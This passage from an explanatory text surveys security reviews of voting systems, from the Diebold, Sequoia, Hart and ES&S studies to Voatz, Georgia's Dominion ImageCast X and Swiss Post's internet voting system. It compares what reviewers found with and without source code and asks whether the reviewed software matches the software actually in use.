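The studies are a fair test of what attackers could do, because attackers could also have obtained the machines. Appel (2007) told the New Jersey court in *Certification of February 7, 2007* that vendors no longer had a good argument, if they ever had, for objecting that researchers were lucky to get them. Buncombe County had sold 136 machines in 18 lots, for between $7 and $140 a lot, and a dishonest buyer could have bid as easily as he did.

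Relying on luck to obtain machines is a serious weakness for auditors. Feldman and colleagues said that they studied Diebold's machine because they had one, and that competing products might be no safer. Machines that reach researchers by chance are also likely to be old. The Princeton team's software was four years old, and New Jersey was using a much later version of the AVC Advantage than the one sold in North Carolina. An auditor can download an AI model whose developer has published the weights, but can't buy a surplus copy of a model that runs only on its developer's computers.

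The size of a system also matters. The AVC Advantage was a simple machine built with early-1980s technology, and its program was small enough for a few people to analyse. Diebold's touchscreen machine ran a version of Windows, and its operating system alone took up 3.3 megabytes compressed. At 35 kilobytes per two person-weeks, one person would need more than three and a half years to analyse the operating system, not counting the voting program. Much of it was standard Microsoft software, which an examiner might skip, but that would mean trusting it without checking it.

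## Reading the source code of voting systems

The leaked code that helped the Princeton team in 2006 had appeared on the internet about three years earlier. It came from a Diebold repository, an archive of every version of a program and a log of the changes. In *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*, Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues (2004) studied the 49,609 lines that ran the company's touchscreen machine, in a version from April 2002. They first released their results in July 2003. They compiled the program and ran it on ordinary Windows computers, which confirmed that it was complete, but they didn't have the code for GEMS, the central software that sets up elections and adds up the results.

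### What the Diebold code revealed

The machine checked a smartcard to decide whether someone could vote, but the check used no cryptography, so voters could program their own cards to vote as often as they liked or end the election early. The machine encrypted stored votes, but the key was part of the program, so anyone with a copy of the program could read and change the records on every machine that ran it. It also stored votes in the order people cast them. A poll worker who noted who used a machine and when, and later obtained its records, could work out how each person had voted.

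Kohno and colleagues argued that outsiders could have discovered and carried out even the worst of the attacks they described without the source code. The source-code repository was more valuable as evidence of how Diebold developed its software. They could see from its log that the encryption key had not changed since December 1998. Many of the programmers' comments about unfinished work stayed in place for months while other code changed around them. Each programmer seemed free to alter any part of the program without approval. The only sign of a review was a log entry about a stylistic change, the removal of "multiple exit points" from some code to satisfy the testing laboratory Wyle.

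### Maryland's follow-up reviews

Diebold replied that the researchers had studied old software outside the conditions of a real election. Maryland was spending more than $55 million on the machines, so it had good reason to check. In August 2003 the governor ordered an independent analysis. Government Technology reported that the job went to SAIC, a contractor that already provided security services to the state.

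SAIC spent three weeks interviewing staff, visiting sites and examining documents, hardware and software. In its *Risk Assessment Report Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting System and Processes* (2003), SAIC made many of the same observations about the code as the researchers and accepted that many of their statements were "technically correct". It added that the researchers did not fully understand how Maryland ran its elections, and that the state's procedures reduced or removed many of the weaknesses. But in many cases those procedures fell short of best practice or the state's own security policy, and SAIC concluded that the system was "at high risk of compromise".

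SAIC also found problems that reading the code could not have revealed. The state election board had connected its GEMS server to an internal network, relied on Diebold to install the certified version of the software, and did not require anyone to review the audit logs. Diebold was right that code alone gives an incomplete picture, but SAIC's findings beyond the code were hardly more reassuring.

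The Maryland State Board of Elections drew up an action plan and kept the machines. The state then paid another company, RABA Technologies, about $75,000 to attack them. According to the newspaper report *Md. computer testers cast a vote*, RABA's testers picked the locks, voted more than once, and dialled into the central software, where they could have changed vote totals. Kohno and colleagues note that RABA also used two of their attacks in a mock election. In one attack, the testers rearranged the ballot so that people voted for the wrong candidates.

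eWeek's *Primary Concerns* reported that Maryland responded with tamper-proof tape and new, random passwords for the key cards before its March 2004 primary. These were quick repairs, but the system's flaws lay largely in its design. Michael Wertheimer, a RABA director who had spent 21 years at the National Security Agency, guessed that his team had "only scratched the surface".

### California's top-to-bottom review

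In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned a much larger review from the University of California. It covered voting systems from Diebold (soon renamed Premier), Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. According to the California Secretary of State, each system had its own source-code team, red team and document team, and other reviewers checked whether voters with disabilities and voters who needed languages other than English could use the machines.

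The eight reviewers of Sequoia's code began work on 31 May, received the code on 7 June and delivered their report on 20 July. They read the code in a locked room at Berkeley. *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) describes more than 800,000 lines in several programming languages, about 16 times as much as Kohno and colleagues had studied. The code covered the touchscreen machines, the ballot scanners and the central software.

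They traced most of the worst flaws to four structural weaknesses:

- **Data integrity.** A poll worker carrying a results cartridge back to the county office could change the votes on it and, in some cases, add results for other precincts.
- **Cryptography.** The reviewers could easily get around it in every case they examined. Sequoia had apparently built the same keys into all its hardware, so someone with a machine from another state could extract the keys that protected elections in California.
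- **Access control.** The passwords and logs on the central computers did little to stop an insider from tampering with them.
- **Software engineering.** The code contained many programming errors, and some of it did not do what its comments and documentation described.

Reading the source code also let Blaze and colleagues conclude that every software mechanism for sending results or updating software lacked reliable protection against tampering. A tester without the code might have broken several of these mechanisms but would have struggled to list them all.

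*Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* (Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues, 2007) reached a similar conclusion about design, stressing that many of the weaknesses were intended features that an attacker could misuse, rather than bugs. Hart's devices mostly accepted instructions from any other device that appeared to belong to the system. A voter could plug into an unprotected cable at the polling place and take over a touchscreen machine. That machine could then infect SERVO, the program that counties used to back up and check their devices, and SERVO could reprogram every polling-place device in the county.

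The Hart team tested some steps of the county-wide attack but ran out of time to try it from start to finish. Reading code can reveal how far an attack might spread, but someone still has to show that it works on real equipment, which was the red teams' job. Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008), who attacked Sequoia's system, describe their task as identifying, building and carrying out attacks. The sample Sequoia machines were in Sacramento, mainly for the red team's use, and the code reviewers had very little access to them.

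On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and reapproved them on stricter conditions. Balzarotti and colleagues call this decertification, but counties could keep using the equipment if they met the conditions. A system from a fourth vendor, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), lost its approval the same day and regained it, with conditions, in January 2008 after source-code and red-team reviews of that system.

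### Ohio's reviews with and without the code

In the same year, Ohio's Secretary of State, Jennifer Brunner, ordered EVEREST, a study of voting systems from ES&S, Hart and Premier. University teams and a group of security consultants received the source code and the machines. MicroSolved, a security company, attacked the same systems over the same period without the source code. *Project EVEREST* (Brunner, 2007) reports both sets of results.

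A seven-member team from the University of Pennsylvania had ten weeks to review nearly 670,000 lines of ES&S code. *Security Evaluation of ES&S Voting Machines and Election Management System*, by Aviv, Cerný and colleagues, describes a touchscreen machine that poll workers controlled with a palm-sized infrared cartridge. The team found that the machine also accepted a special "quality assurance" cartridge that bypassed every password check. None of the manuals or training materials the team received mentioned this cartridge. Its messages differed from those of an ordinary cartridge by a single character. A voter could imitate it with a handheld computer and a small magnet, and erase all the votes on the machine.

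MicroSolved noticed that a magnet could switch the machine on. It also got access to many of the unprotected ports, but it could not tamper with the messages passing through them, so it could not show that many of the attacks it had imagined would work.

The most serious attack used several parts of the ES&S system in turn. A voter could take over one touchscreen machine, which would write malicious data along with its election results. When officials loaded the results into Unity, the county's central software, the data would give the attacker control of it. Before the next election, Unity would install altered software on the county's other machines.

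Aviv and colleagues say that MicroSolved was unaware of this danger to Unity, but Brunner reports that it crashed a touchscreen machine with an altered memory card and warned that an attacker might use the same route to pass malicious code to Unity. MicroSolved had therefore recognised at least part of the danger, while the reviewers who had the source code figured out how the attack would work.

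| Part of the system | MicroSolved, without source code | Reviewers with source code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ES&S touchscreen machine | Crashed it with an altered memory card | Found ways to take control of it through the cartridge slot |
| ES&S central software | Found poor passwords, trouble with malformed files and a way to edit vote totals | Found that results from a single precinct could take it over |
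| Hart touchscreen machine and its controller | Could not get around their operating modes | Found that a voter could take over the touchscreen machine through an unprotected connection |

MicroSolved called Hart's touchscreen machine and controller "quite resistant to physical attack". A reader with only that report might have thought they were the safest part of the system. Inguva and colleagues, who had read the code in California a few months earlier, reported the contrary finding in the table. *EVEREST* (McDaniel, Butler and colleagues, 2007), the Ohio review, also lists insecure communication between the two devices among Hart's flaws.

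The reviews differed in more than access to source code. Aviv and colleagues acknowledge that resources and scope also differed, and that the commercial studies found a few problems their own review missed. They attribute much of their success to looking for weak spots as an attacker would, instead of following a standard procedure. They are also judging their own work against a competitor's. Still, reviewers with source code can quickly find details like the undocumented cartridge and the machine's message format, which outsiders have to reconstruct.

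McDaniel and colleagues write that people with only limited access to voting equipment could have identified most of the problems. They meant determined attackers, who can take as long as they like. MicroSolved had about two months for three systems, which may be why its results seem to conflict with this claim.

### What the code reviewers could not rule out

None of these teams read all the code. Blaze and colleagues estimated that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour under ideal conditions, and that reading the whole Sequoia system would have taken their team more than a year. Even if all eight had done nothing but read for 40 hours a week, they would have covered about a quarter of it by the deadline. Instead they looked at the overall design and read the code that mattered most for security more closely.

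Reviewers also miss flaws in code they do read. Blaze and colleagues considered that a manual review that found half of all the problems would be doing very well. The earlier formula for the chance of finding at least one of k flaws in a fraction c of a program assumed that examiners recognise every flaw in the part they study. If they recognise only a fraction d, the chance falls to

1 − (1 − cd)^k

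If a team reads a quarter of the code and finds half of the flaws in it, its chance of finding any given flaw, cd, is 0.125. The team would then have a 74% chance of finding at least one flaw in a program with ten serious flaws, but only a 13% chance in a program with one. Aviv and colleagues accept that if a review like theirs had found nothing, that would have been only weak evidence that the system had no vulnerabilities.

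The number of reported flaws is also a poor measure of how many exist. The Sequoia team was testing whether the system was secure against tampering. Once it had strong evidence that an attacker could tamper with one part, it moved on to another, because an attacker gains little from having thirty ways to do the same damage instead of three. This was a sensible use of six weeks, but a vendor could fix every reported flaw and still leave similar ones in place.

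Deliberate sabotage is harder to find than a mistake. Blaze and colleagues warned that their review was particularly unlikely to find a back door that a malicious programmer had disguised. This casts doubt on NIST's expectation that testers would find sabotage by examining the code. Ohio's reviewers did find the ES&S cartridge that bypassed passwords, but it was undocumented rather than disguised. At Diebold, Kohno and colleagues thought any of the programmers could have inserted a back door and might not have been caught, partly because the code was poorly documented.

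Some code never reached the reviewers. In Ohio, the vendors withheld libraries they had bought from other companies, saying their licences did not allow them to share the code. McDaniel and colleagues could only observe how this software behaved, which they called a "very limited and ineffective method". The Ohio teams also did not examine the high-speed scanners that Hart and Premier supplied for absentee ballots, although absentee voters cast more than 30% of the votes in a typical California county.

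Reviewers also need the tools that turn source code into a working program, so that they can change a line, rebuild the program and see what happens. McDaniel and colleagues considered this one of the main advantages of having the code, but Hart and ES&S did not supply the tools. Premier's tools arrived on 16 November, when the team was already turning to its final report. The Sequoia team also lacked a complete set, so it could not check whether the code it read matched the program on the machines.

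### What documents and people added

Code shows what a program does, but reviewers need other sources to learn what its designers intended and how people use it. The Sequoia team relied on operators' manuals to understand how a county might run an election, and it often consulted the red team and the document team. The document reviewers had the certification laboratories' reports, the state's own test results and the manuals. In Ohio, the ES&S team could tell that the password bypass was undocumented only because it had the manuals to compare with the code.

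Each of Ohio's vendors sent at least one employee to explain its system and answered technical questions throughout the study. The ES&S code reviewers also worked alongside WebWise Security, consultants who developed and tested attacks on the same equipment. Several of the consultants had done similar work on Sequoia's system in California.

Whether a flaw matters can depend on how a county runs its elections. California excluded election procedures from the Sequoia team's review, so Blaze and colleagues could not say which of their attacks would succeed in a given county. They warned, however, that the existing locks, seals and procedures seemed designed for much safer software. Ohio asked its reviewers to consider procedures and gave them two experts to help. The reviewers suggested some safeguards, but for many flaws they could not think of a practical procedure that would compensate adequately.

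Officials from 12 Ohio counties then read the results. The three who reviewed MicroSolved's work, all from counties that used Premier's machines, found it useful but did not believe that every attack it described on Hart's system was possible.

Full access to earlier reviews would also have helped. California had published its findings without the sensitive details, and the Ohio teams asked for the full versions. After weeks of negotiation, Premier let the Penn State team read the reports on its system, with a lawyer present and limits on note-taking, but only on 19 November, when the review was essentially over. Hart never agreed, and McDaniel and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out one of the flaws that California had reported in Hart's system. They also spent part of their limited time working out routine facts about the systems that the California reviewers already knew.

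## Voting systems examined twice with different access

Ohio deliberately gave two groups of reviewers different access to the same machines. Later, more than one team examined each of three other systems within a short period: Voatz, an American app for voting by phone; Georgia's touchscreen machines; and Swiss Post's internet voting system. The teams had different access, though nobody had planned it that way, so we can see what the team with more access found that the other missed.

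### Voatz from the app alone

In the 2018 general election, 144 military personnel stationed overseas used Voatz to vote in West Virginia. Denver and counties in Utah and Oregon later tried it. Its maker, also called Voatz, said it protected votes with a blockchain, a ledger that several computers keep jointly so that nobody can secretly change an old entry. The company declined to publish a detailed design, citing its intellectual property.

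Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, in *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*, analysed Voatz using only its Android app. The three MIT researchers converted the compiled version available on 1 January 2020 back into something close to source code. They chose not to connect to Voatz's servers, for legal and ethical reasons. In 2018 the company had reported a University of Michigan researcher who was analysing the app, and the FBI had investigated. The MIT team instead worked out what replies the app expected and wrote a substitute server of about 1,200 lines to supply them, so that the team could register and vote in mock elections.

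Although the researchers called this approach "purely black-box", they had the app's program to study, so their work was closer to the university studies of second-hand voting machines than to a certification laboratory's trial election.

They found an attacker in control of a voter's phone could switch off the app's anti-malware software with four lines of code and change the vote while the screen still showed the voter's choice. An eight-digit PIN protected the data stored on the phone, and a laptop could try all 100 million possibilities in about two days. Someone who could only watch the network traffic might learn how a person had voted, because the length of the encrypted message depended on the choices in it. Anyone in control of Voatz's server could read votes, or change them before they reached the blockchain.

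This last attack involved a server that the researchers had never seen, so they assumed, in Voatz's favor, that the blockchain recorded every message and that nobody could alter it. The server could still substitute a different vote before it reached the blockchain, because the app never checked what was recorded there. The researchers also listed what they couldn't confirm, including what Voatz stored on the blockchain.

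Free Speech For People (2020) reports that CISA, the federal agency responsible for protecting election infrastructure, found the research credible and put the researchers in touch with Voatz. Voatz rejected the study, replying that the app was at least 27 versions old and that the researchers should have tested their claims on the latest version through its public bug bounty programme, as nearly 100 others had. Nobody outside the company could settle its other objection, which was that the researchers had imagined how its servers worked and so their claims about the system as a whole were invalid.

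### Voatz with its source code and staff

Another team, from the security company Trail of Bits, already had the code. According to its *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020), the company was hired in December 2019 by Voatz and Tusk Philanthropies, which had helped pay for the pilot elections. Five engineers spent 12 person-weeks on the review between 21 January and 21 February 2020. They received more than 168,000 lines of code for the server, the phone apps and the administrators' website.

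Edwards, Smith and colleagues (2020) describe 48 findings in *Voatz Security Assessment Volume I of II*. They rated 16 high severity, 12 medium and 10 low. They listed four for information only and could not determine the severity of the other six.

On 5 February the engineers received an anonymous summary of the MIT work and checked its six claims against the code. They confirmed five outright. The sixth was that the length of a message could reveal a vote. Voatz said it had since made the app pad its messages, but the engineers couldn't find this in the code they had. They also compared the code with the September 2019 version that MIT had studied and found no change that substantially affected MIT's claims, so the app's age was not a good reason to dismiss the study. The researchers' inference about the server was also right. The engineers added only that changing a vote already on the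 blockchain would also require control of the blockchain, for which the server held the credentials.

Sorting the 48 findings by where they occurred shows how much had been out of MIT's reach.

| Part of Voatz | Findings | High severity | What the MIT team had |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server | 27 | 11 | Only the messages the app sent and expected |
| Android app | 13 | 5 | The compiled program |
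| iPhone app | 8 | 0 | Nothing, as it did not examine this app |

Some of the server flaws were basic. A source file contained an administrator's password for Voatz's Amazon cloud service. One voter could unregister another voter's phone, and anyone who knew about certain leftover test settings could skip the text-message check during registration. A modified app could choose its own "audit token", the anonymous code on a ballot, and this could confuse a later audit. The MIT team could tell from the app that the server's key exchange lacked authentication, but it had no way to find most of the other server flaws.

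With the code, the engineers could also check for a "mixnet", a chain of servers that shuffles votes so that nobody can link them to voters. Voatz's website said that a mixnet made ballots anonymous, but Edwards and colleagues found none in the code they received. They also concluded that an administrator with access to the servers could work out who had cast which vote, alter votes, and invalidate the audit records.

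Auditors found other problems only by talking to the company. Edwards and Glas (2020), in *Voatz Security Assessment Volume II of II*, report 31 findings from eight meetings with Voatz's staff. The company did not log the commands its administrators gave. It kept other logs too briefly because of the cost, and it did not require two people to be present for sensitive work. Its staff also had full access to voters' personal information. Much of this concerns how the company worked, so even a perfect review of the source code would not have revealed it.

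### What limited the insiders

Voatz provided some of the requested access late and some not at all. The engineers asked for the code and a working server on 9 January. Most of the code arrived on 22 and 23 January, but the server did not arrive until 13 February, the second-to-last scheduled day. Other auditors were also using the server, so Voatz asked the engineers to avoid attacks that would disrupt those auditors. Voatz never provided the code for the audit website. On 6 February the engineers discovered that someone had deleted 883 files from the server's code repository just before the handover, including documentation that would have helped them earlier.

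As a result, nearly all their findings came from reading the code. Each engineer had to read almost 3,000 lines a day to cover everything even minimally. Blaze and colleagues considered 100 lines an hour realistic, which is 800 in an eight-hour day. Because of this pace, Trail of Bits expected the system to have flaws it had not found. Unlike Trail of Bits, the outsiders had run the whole voting process, though only against their own imitation of the server.

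Edwards and colleagues also looked at four earlier reviews, none of which had prevented the use of the app:

- In July 2018 a security company, whose name they redacted, tested the phone apps, apparently without source code. It reported four low-severity problems with settings.
- In October 2018 TLDR Security took a broad look at the company's systems and found four high-severity problems, including poor password management.
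- In December 2018 ShiftState Security looked back at the West Virginia election. It did not review the app or its code, but it learned that the anti-malware software had not been switched on during the pilot.
- In October 2019 CISA spent a week looking for signs that someone had already broken into the servers and found none.

The July 2018 review is the most useful comparison with MIT's because both teams examined the apps without source code. The 2018 review found four minor problems, while MIT's found ways to steal votes. The app may have changed in between, and the earlier report doesn't say how long the work took, but the type of access can hardly explain the difference. ShiftState found that one of the app's protections was not running in the first federal election to use it. Specter and colleagues had no way to know this, and had carefully worked out how to defeat that protection.

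When Trail of Bits checked the fixes in late February, Voatz had addressed eight of the 48 technical findings and partly addressed six. Voatz (2020) later announced that it was the first remote voting platform to complete comprehensive testing at a federally accredited laboratory, and that nobody had ever breached one of its elections. The second claim is weak reassurance because, a few months earlier, Voatz had not been logging its administrators' commands.

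### Georgia's touchscreen machines

Most in-person voters in Georgia use the ImageCast X, a touchscreen device made by Dominion Voting Systems. It is a ballot-marking device, meaning it prints the voter's choices on paper instead of storing them. The printout lists the choices as text and repeats them in a QR code. A separate scanner counts the votes from the QR code, which voters can't read.

A group of voters and campaigners had been suing the state over its voting machines since 2017. In September 2020 the court let them have the new device tested. Halderman, who had taken part in the 2006 Princeton study and was by then at the University of Michigan, tested it with Drew Springall of Auburn University. They received a device and a scanner, set up as for a real Georgia election, and the access cards and passwords that poll workers use. Halderman's account of what they received does not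 mention source code. A protective order kept the work confidential, and a camera recorded it continuously. The investigation took about 12 person-weeks, the same as Trail of Bits' review of the Voatz code.

The two researchers found vulnerabilities in almost every part of the device that an attacker might reach. Anyone could attach a keyboard, exit the voting program with a common key combination and install other software. The researchers made a counterfeit technician's card that would unlock any of Georgia's devices. They could also rewrite the device's logs with its own text editor.

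The worst flaw was in how the device loaded election files. Before each election, county staff use a central computer to prepare files describing the ballot, then copy them to every device with USB sticks. The files arrive in a compressed archive, and the device unpacked them to whatever location their names specified, even over its own system files. An attacker could use this to install a program, and a second weakness gave that program full control of the device. Someone who broke into the central computer could therefore infect all the county's ballot-marking devices without going near them.

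CISA tested and confirmed the claims. Its *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (2022) lists nine vulnerabilities that "should be mitigated as soon as possible". It says an attacker would need access to a device or the central computer, or a way to alter files before officials loaded them. CISA had no evidence that anyone had used the flaws in an election, and thought careful precautions could prevent or detect such attacks.

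Accredited laboratories had tested the device repeatedly, and the Election Assistance Commission had certified it. According to Halderman, the commission said that none of the vulnerabilities violated its requirements. The Election Assistance Commission (2022) warned that other systems, including those from other manufacturers, might have similar undiscovered flaws.

### MITRE's review without the machine

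Dominion hired MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the federal government, to assess Halderman's claims. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) covers work done between 14 March and 29 April 2022. The reviewers had Halderman's report and Dominion's technical documentation, but no voting equipment and none of Halderman's attack software.

They therefore assumed that his attacks worked as he described. In their view, a security researcher with unrestricted access and the passwords could probably break into any manufacturer's device. They assessed whether someone could use the attacks to change the result of a real Georgia election. They described six scenarios and rated each for difficulty, time, the chance of detection and the number of votes it could affect.

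MITRE concluded that all six attacks were "operationally infeasible". Five would affect only one device at a time, and so too few votes to matter. The sixth, through the central computer, could affect many devices, but an attacker would need access to Dominion's software and hardware, and MITRE expected election offices to prevent that. In a footnote, MITRE stated that it was assuming "strict and effective controlled access" to both.

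That assumption was already false. Skoglund (2022), an expert witness for the plaintiffs suing the state, reported that in January 2021 a firm in Coffee County, Georgia, made complete copies of the software and data from the central computer, the central scanner and the ballot-marking devices, and of the media used to program the polling-place scanners. Over the next six months the material reached at least ten people in at least seven organisations. Two other visitors had more than 13 hours of access to the system. The *Opinion and Order* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia says that the breach has serious consequences for the future security of the state's elections, and that the plaintiffs first discovered it in 2021, before MITRE began.

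Halderman argued that this access was enough to develop and test any of his attacks. He also thought that nobody could expect Georgia to guard its equipment perfectly in all 159 counties. A simple calculation supports him. If each county had an independent 1% chance of a serious lapse in a given year, the chance of at least one lapse somewhere would be

1 − 0.99^159 ≈ 0.80

One lapse could give an attacker a copy of the software used throughout Georgia, even though it would not let the attacker change votes across the state. More than 25 experts in computer and election security wrote to MITRE's chief executive in June 2023, asking him to withdraw the report.

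### Could procedures make up for the flaws?

Georgia replied that Halderman had found the flaws in the machines only because he had unique access, and that security procedures would stop a real attack, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. In a statement that AllOnGeorgia reprinted, Dominion's chief executive said that a security assessment should consider every safeguard, including poll-watchers, access controls and audits, and that the review in the lawsuit had not.

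SAIC's review for Maryland covered procedures, drawing on site visits and interviews with staff. MITRE considered Georgia's laws, election practices and official procedures, and listed the controls it assumed were in place, but it did not describe visiting any county to see whether officials followed them. So MITRE lacked access to the election offices as well as the equipment, although its conclusion depended on what officials did there.

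Its strongest argument was that a risk-limiting audit of the paper ballots could expose fraud from five of the six attacks. Those attacks would alter the barcode, but officials go by the printed text in an audit. They check a random sample of ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won.

Halderman objected that Georgia required such an audit for only one contest every two years, so most results would never get one. He also objected that an attacker could change the text to match the barcode, and then every record would agree on the wrong vote. Only voters could notice the change, and few check their printouts. When Halderman and his students secretly rigged the machines in a mock election to change one vote on every printout, about 6% of the voters reported it. Researchers who observed Georgia voters on the state's behalf in November 2020 found that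 51% barely glanced at their ballots, even after a poll worker's reminder.

State officials then cited the report for claims it could not support. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023) quotes Raffensperger as saying, "This report says it all: voting machines do not flip votes." MITRE had not tested a voting machine, and had assumed for the sake of argument that the attacks could make one flip votes.

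### Two years under seal

Halderman filed his report with the court on 1 July 2021, and Judge Amy Totenberg kept it sealed until June 2023. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, she was concerned that someone could use it to hack an election. Lawyers for Georgia's Secretary of State had the report from the start, but Dominion, the manufacturer, did not. The Daily Beast pointed out at the time that secrecy could prevent the company from working out how to fix its product.

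The court let Dominion see the report in December 2021 and let the researchers send it to CISA in February 2022. Other states that used the device first learned of the flaws from CISA's advisory that June. Halderman complained that the advisory contained too little detail for officials to see why the precautions mattered or which to take first. Dominion wrote new software, which received federal certification in March 2023, but Georgia announced that it would not install the software until after the 2024 presidential election.

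By 2023 the plaintiffs, the Secretary of State, Dominion and CISA had all asked for the report's release. The judge unsealed it with a few narrow redactions, which the researchers had proposed to keep key technical details from attackers. That suggests she could have released a similar version much earlier. While the report was sealed, the people who had copied the software in Coffee County could study it freely, but most election officials could not read about its flaws. The two researchers had no access to the new software when it came out, so they couldn't say whether Dominion had fixed the problems.

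### Swiss Post's internet voting system

Switzerland gave outsiders far more access than Georgia did, before putting its new system into use. Four cantons already offered internet voting with an earlier version of Swiss Post's system, which auditors had certified. The Spanish company Scytl had written the software. Federal rules required Swiss Post to publish the new version's source code, which it did in February 2019. Swiss Post also invited the public to attack a working copy from 25 February to 24 March and offered cash rewards.

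About 3,200 people registered for the test. Nobody broke in or changed a vote, and Swiss Post accepted 16 reports of minor faults. Taken alone, this looked like a good result.

People who wanted the code had to register and accept conditions. Anyone who found a flaw had to report it and normally wait 45 days after their last exchange with the company before publishing. Some researchers refused, and copies of the code soon circulated without the conditions.

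On 12 March, while the public test was still running, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague published a serious flaw they had found by studying the code. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni found it independently. The flaw affected the mixnet, a chain of servers that shuffle the encrypted votes. Each server must prove mathematically that it has not replaced any votes, so that outsiders can check the count without trusting the people who run the servers.

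It relies on a "commitment", a number that fixes a value without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. In simplified form, a server commits to a value m by choosing a random number r and publishing

C = g^r × h^m

where g and h are public numbers and the arithmetic takes place in a suitable mathematical group. The server can't later pretend that it had committed to a different value, provided it doesn't know how g and h are related. But suppose it knows a secret x for which h = g^x. Then C = g^(r + xm), and for any other value m′ the server can calculate

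r′ = r + x(m − m′)

which produces exactly the same C. The server can now open the envelope and show whatever it likes. Scytl's code generated these public numbers in a way that left outsiders unable to tell whether someone knew x. A dishonest operator could therefore replace votes and still publish a proof that passed every check.

Swiss Post confirmed the flaw but pointed out that an attacker would need control of its secure computers and help from insiders. However, the proof was meant to protect voters from such insiders. The need for inside access also explains why 3,200 attackers, who were trying to break in from outside, hadn't found the flaw. Swiss Post also admitted that researchers had identified the error in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it.

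Later in March the same three researchers published a second flaw, which let the server that decrypted the votes turn valid votes into nonsense and still produce a proof that looked correct. A related mistake affected the codes that let voters check that their votes had arrived correctly. The cantons were already using that part of the system, so this mistake had also been missed during certification. Swiss Post withdrew the system before the national vote in May 2019. Edwards and colleagues cited its failure as evidence that such cryptography is extremely hard to implement correctly.

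The discovery also mattered in Australia, where people had already started voting in a New South Wales state election that used iVote, another internet voting system from Scytl. On the day the researchers published the first flaw, the state's electoral commission announced that iVote had it too and that Scytl would correct it. The commission later said that the second flaw did not affect iVote, but Teague examined iVote's code and showed in November 2019 that it did. Voters in New South Wales learned of the first flaw only because Switzerland had made the code of a similar system public.

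Switzerland responded by giving outsiders more freedom. Since July 2022, a federal ordinance has required source code and documentation for internet voting systems to be published, and has let people study the code, discuss it and publish what they find. Three cantons resumed internet voting under the new rules in June 2023.

### Access, time and results

Nobody designed these comparisons as experiments, and the teams differed in more than access. Specter and colleagues and Halderman were looking for attacks, while MITRE was judging, at the manufacturer's request, whether attacks were practical. Lewis, Pereira and Teague knew the mathematics of voting far better than most of the people in the public test. Trail of Bits had a summary of MIT's findings to work from, so it confirmed those findings but did not discover them independently. The last column therefore shows what each team missed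 or left open, which may have had causes other than limited access.

| System and team | Access | Time | Main result | Missed or left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voatz: unnamed company, 2018 | Phone apps, apparently without source code | Not stated | Four low-severity problems | Serious weaknesses that MIT later found in the Android app |
| Voatz: Specter and colleagues | Compiled Android app | A matter of weeks | Ways to read, change or block votes | Most server flaws, the iPhone app, staff practices |
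| Voatz: Edwards and colleagues, Edwards and Glas | Most of the source code, and meetings with staff | 12 person-weeks, plus four for the meetings | 79 findings, and confirmation of most of MIT's claims | The audit website's code, and attacks on a live server |
| Georgia: Halderman and Springall | Device, scanner, access cards and passwords | About 12 person-weeks | Working attacks, one of which could spread across a county | Whether Dominion's later update works |
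| Georgia: MITRE | Halderman's report and Dominion's documents | Just under seven weeks | Judged six attacks infeasible | Whether the attacks work, and whether counties follow the procedures |
| Swiss Post: public test | A working copy to attack, with source code available | Four weeks | 16 minor faults | Serious flaws in the cryptography |
| Swiss Post: Lewis, Pereira and Teague | Source code | About five weeks from its release to the first flaw | False proofs that passed the system's checks | Whether an attacker could get the inside access needed |

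## Whether the reviewed system is the one in use

A review covers one version of a system, so its findings help the public only if that version is the one in use. Reviewers of voting machines could not always confirm this. California's Sequoia team, for example, had no way to check.

### Uncertified software in California

In autumn 2003, California officials were reviewing an upgrade to Diebold's touchscreen software when they learned from company employees that two county registrars had already installed it. Hoffman and Reiterman (2003), in *Secretary of State Orders Audit of All Counties' Voting Systems*, reported that at least one county had used unapproved software in the October recall election. Secretary of State Kevin Shelley ordered an audit of all 58 counties. According to Zetter (2003), in *E-Vote Firm's Bill Comes Due*, the state would not certify a new Diebold model until the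 company paid for the audit of its machines.

*Report on the use of uncertified software in California voting machines* (Alexander, 2003) describes the December meeting at which the state released the first audit results. All 17 counties with Diebold equipment were using some software or firmware that California had not certified. The latest certified version of GEMS, the central software, was 117.17, but the auditors found at least five later versions in use. Three counties, including Los Angeles, had versions without federal approval.

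The state had not examined the newer versions, which may have been better or worse than the certified one. That summer, Diebold had dismissed the study by Kohno and colleagues because it concerned old software.

A state staff report in April 2004 concluded that Diebold had jeopardised the March primary, partly by seeking last-minute certification of products that had not completed federal testing, according to VotersUnite's *Voting Machine Mess-up Du Jour* (2004). Ten days later Shelley withdrew approval from electronic voting machines statewide. The Los Angeles Times' *State Blocks Digital Voting* reported that ten counties could reapply if they met 23 conditions, such as offering paper ballots to voters who wanted them and giving the state the software code. Shelley banned Diebold's newest model in the other four counties and said the company had lied about how close it was to federal approval.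 Diebold disputed this, but in November it agreed to pay $2.6 million to settle a lawsuit over misleading claims about security and certification, according to Nextgov's *Calif. settles with Diebold* (2004).

Avi Rubin, one of Kohno's co-authors, told Democracy Now! that the state had acted because Diebold had made unauthorised changes in the field, not because of security flaws as such. Another vendor, ES&S, faced a similar accusation in 2007, when California said it had delivered hundreds of ballot-marking machines before they were federally certified. ABC News' *California Challenges E-Voting Systems* reported that the state would seek up to $9.7 million plus the cost of the machines.

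### Matching the installed program to the reviewed code

Version numbers can expose a careless vendor, but an altered program can display any number its author chooses. Officials can get stronger evidence by starting with a witnessed build, in which observers watch a tester compile the reviewed source code on a clean computer with known tools. This links the finished program to the code the reviewers read.

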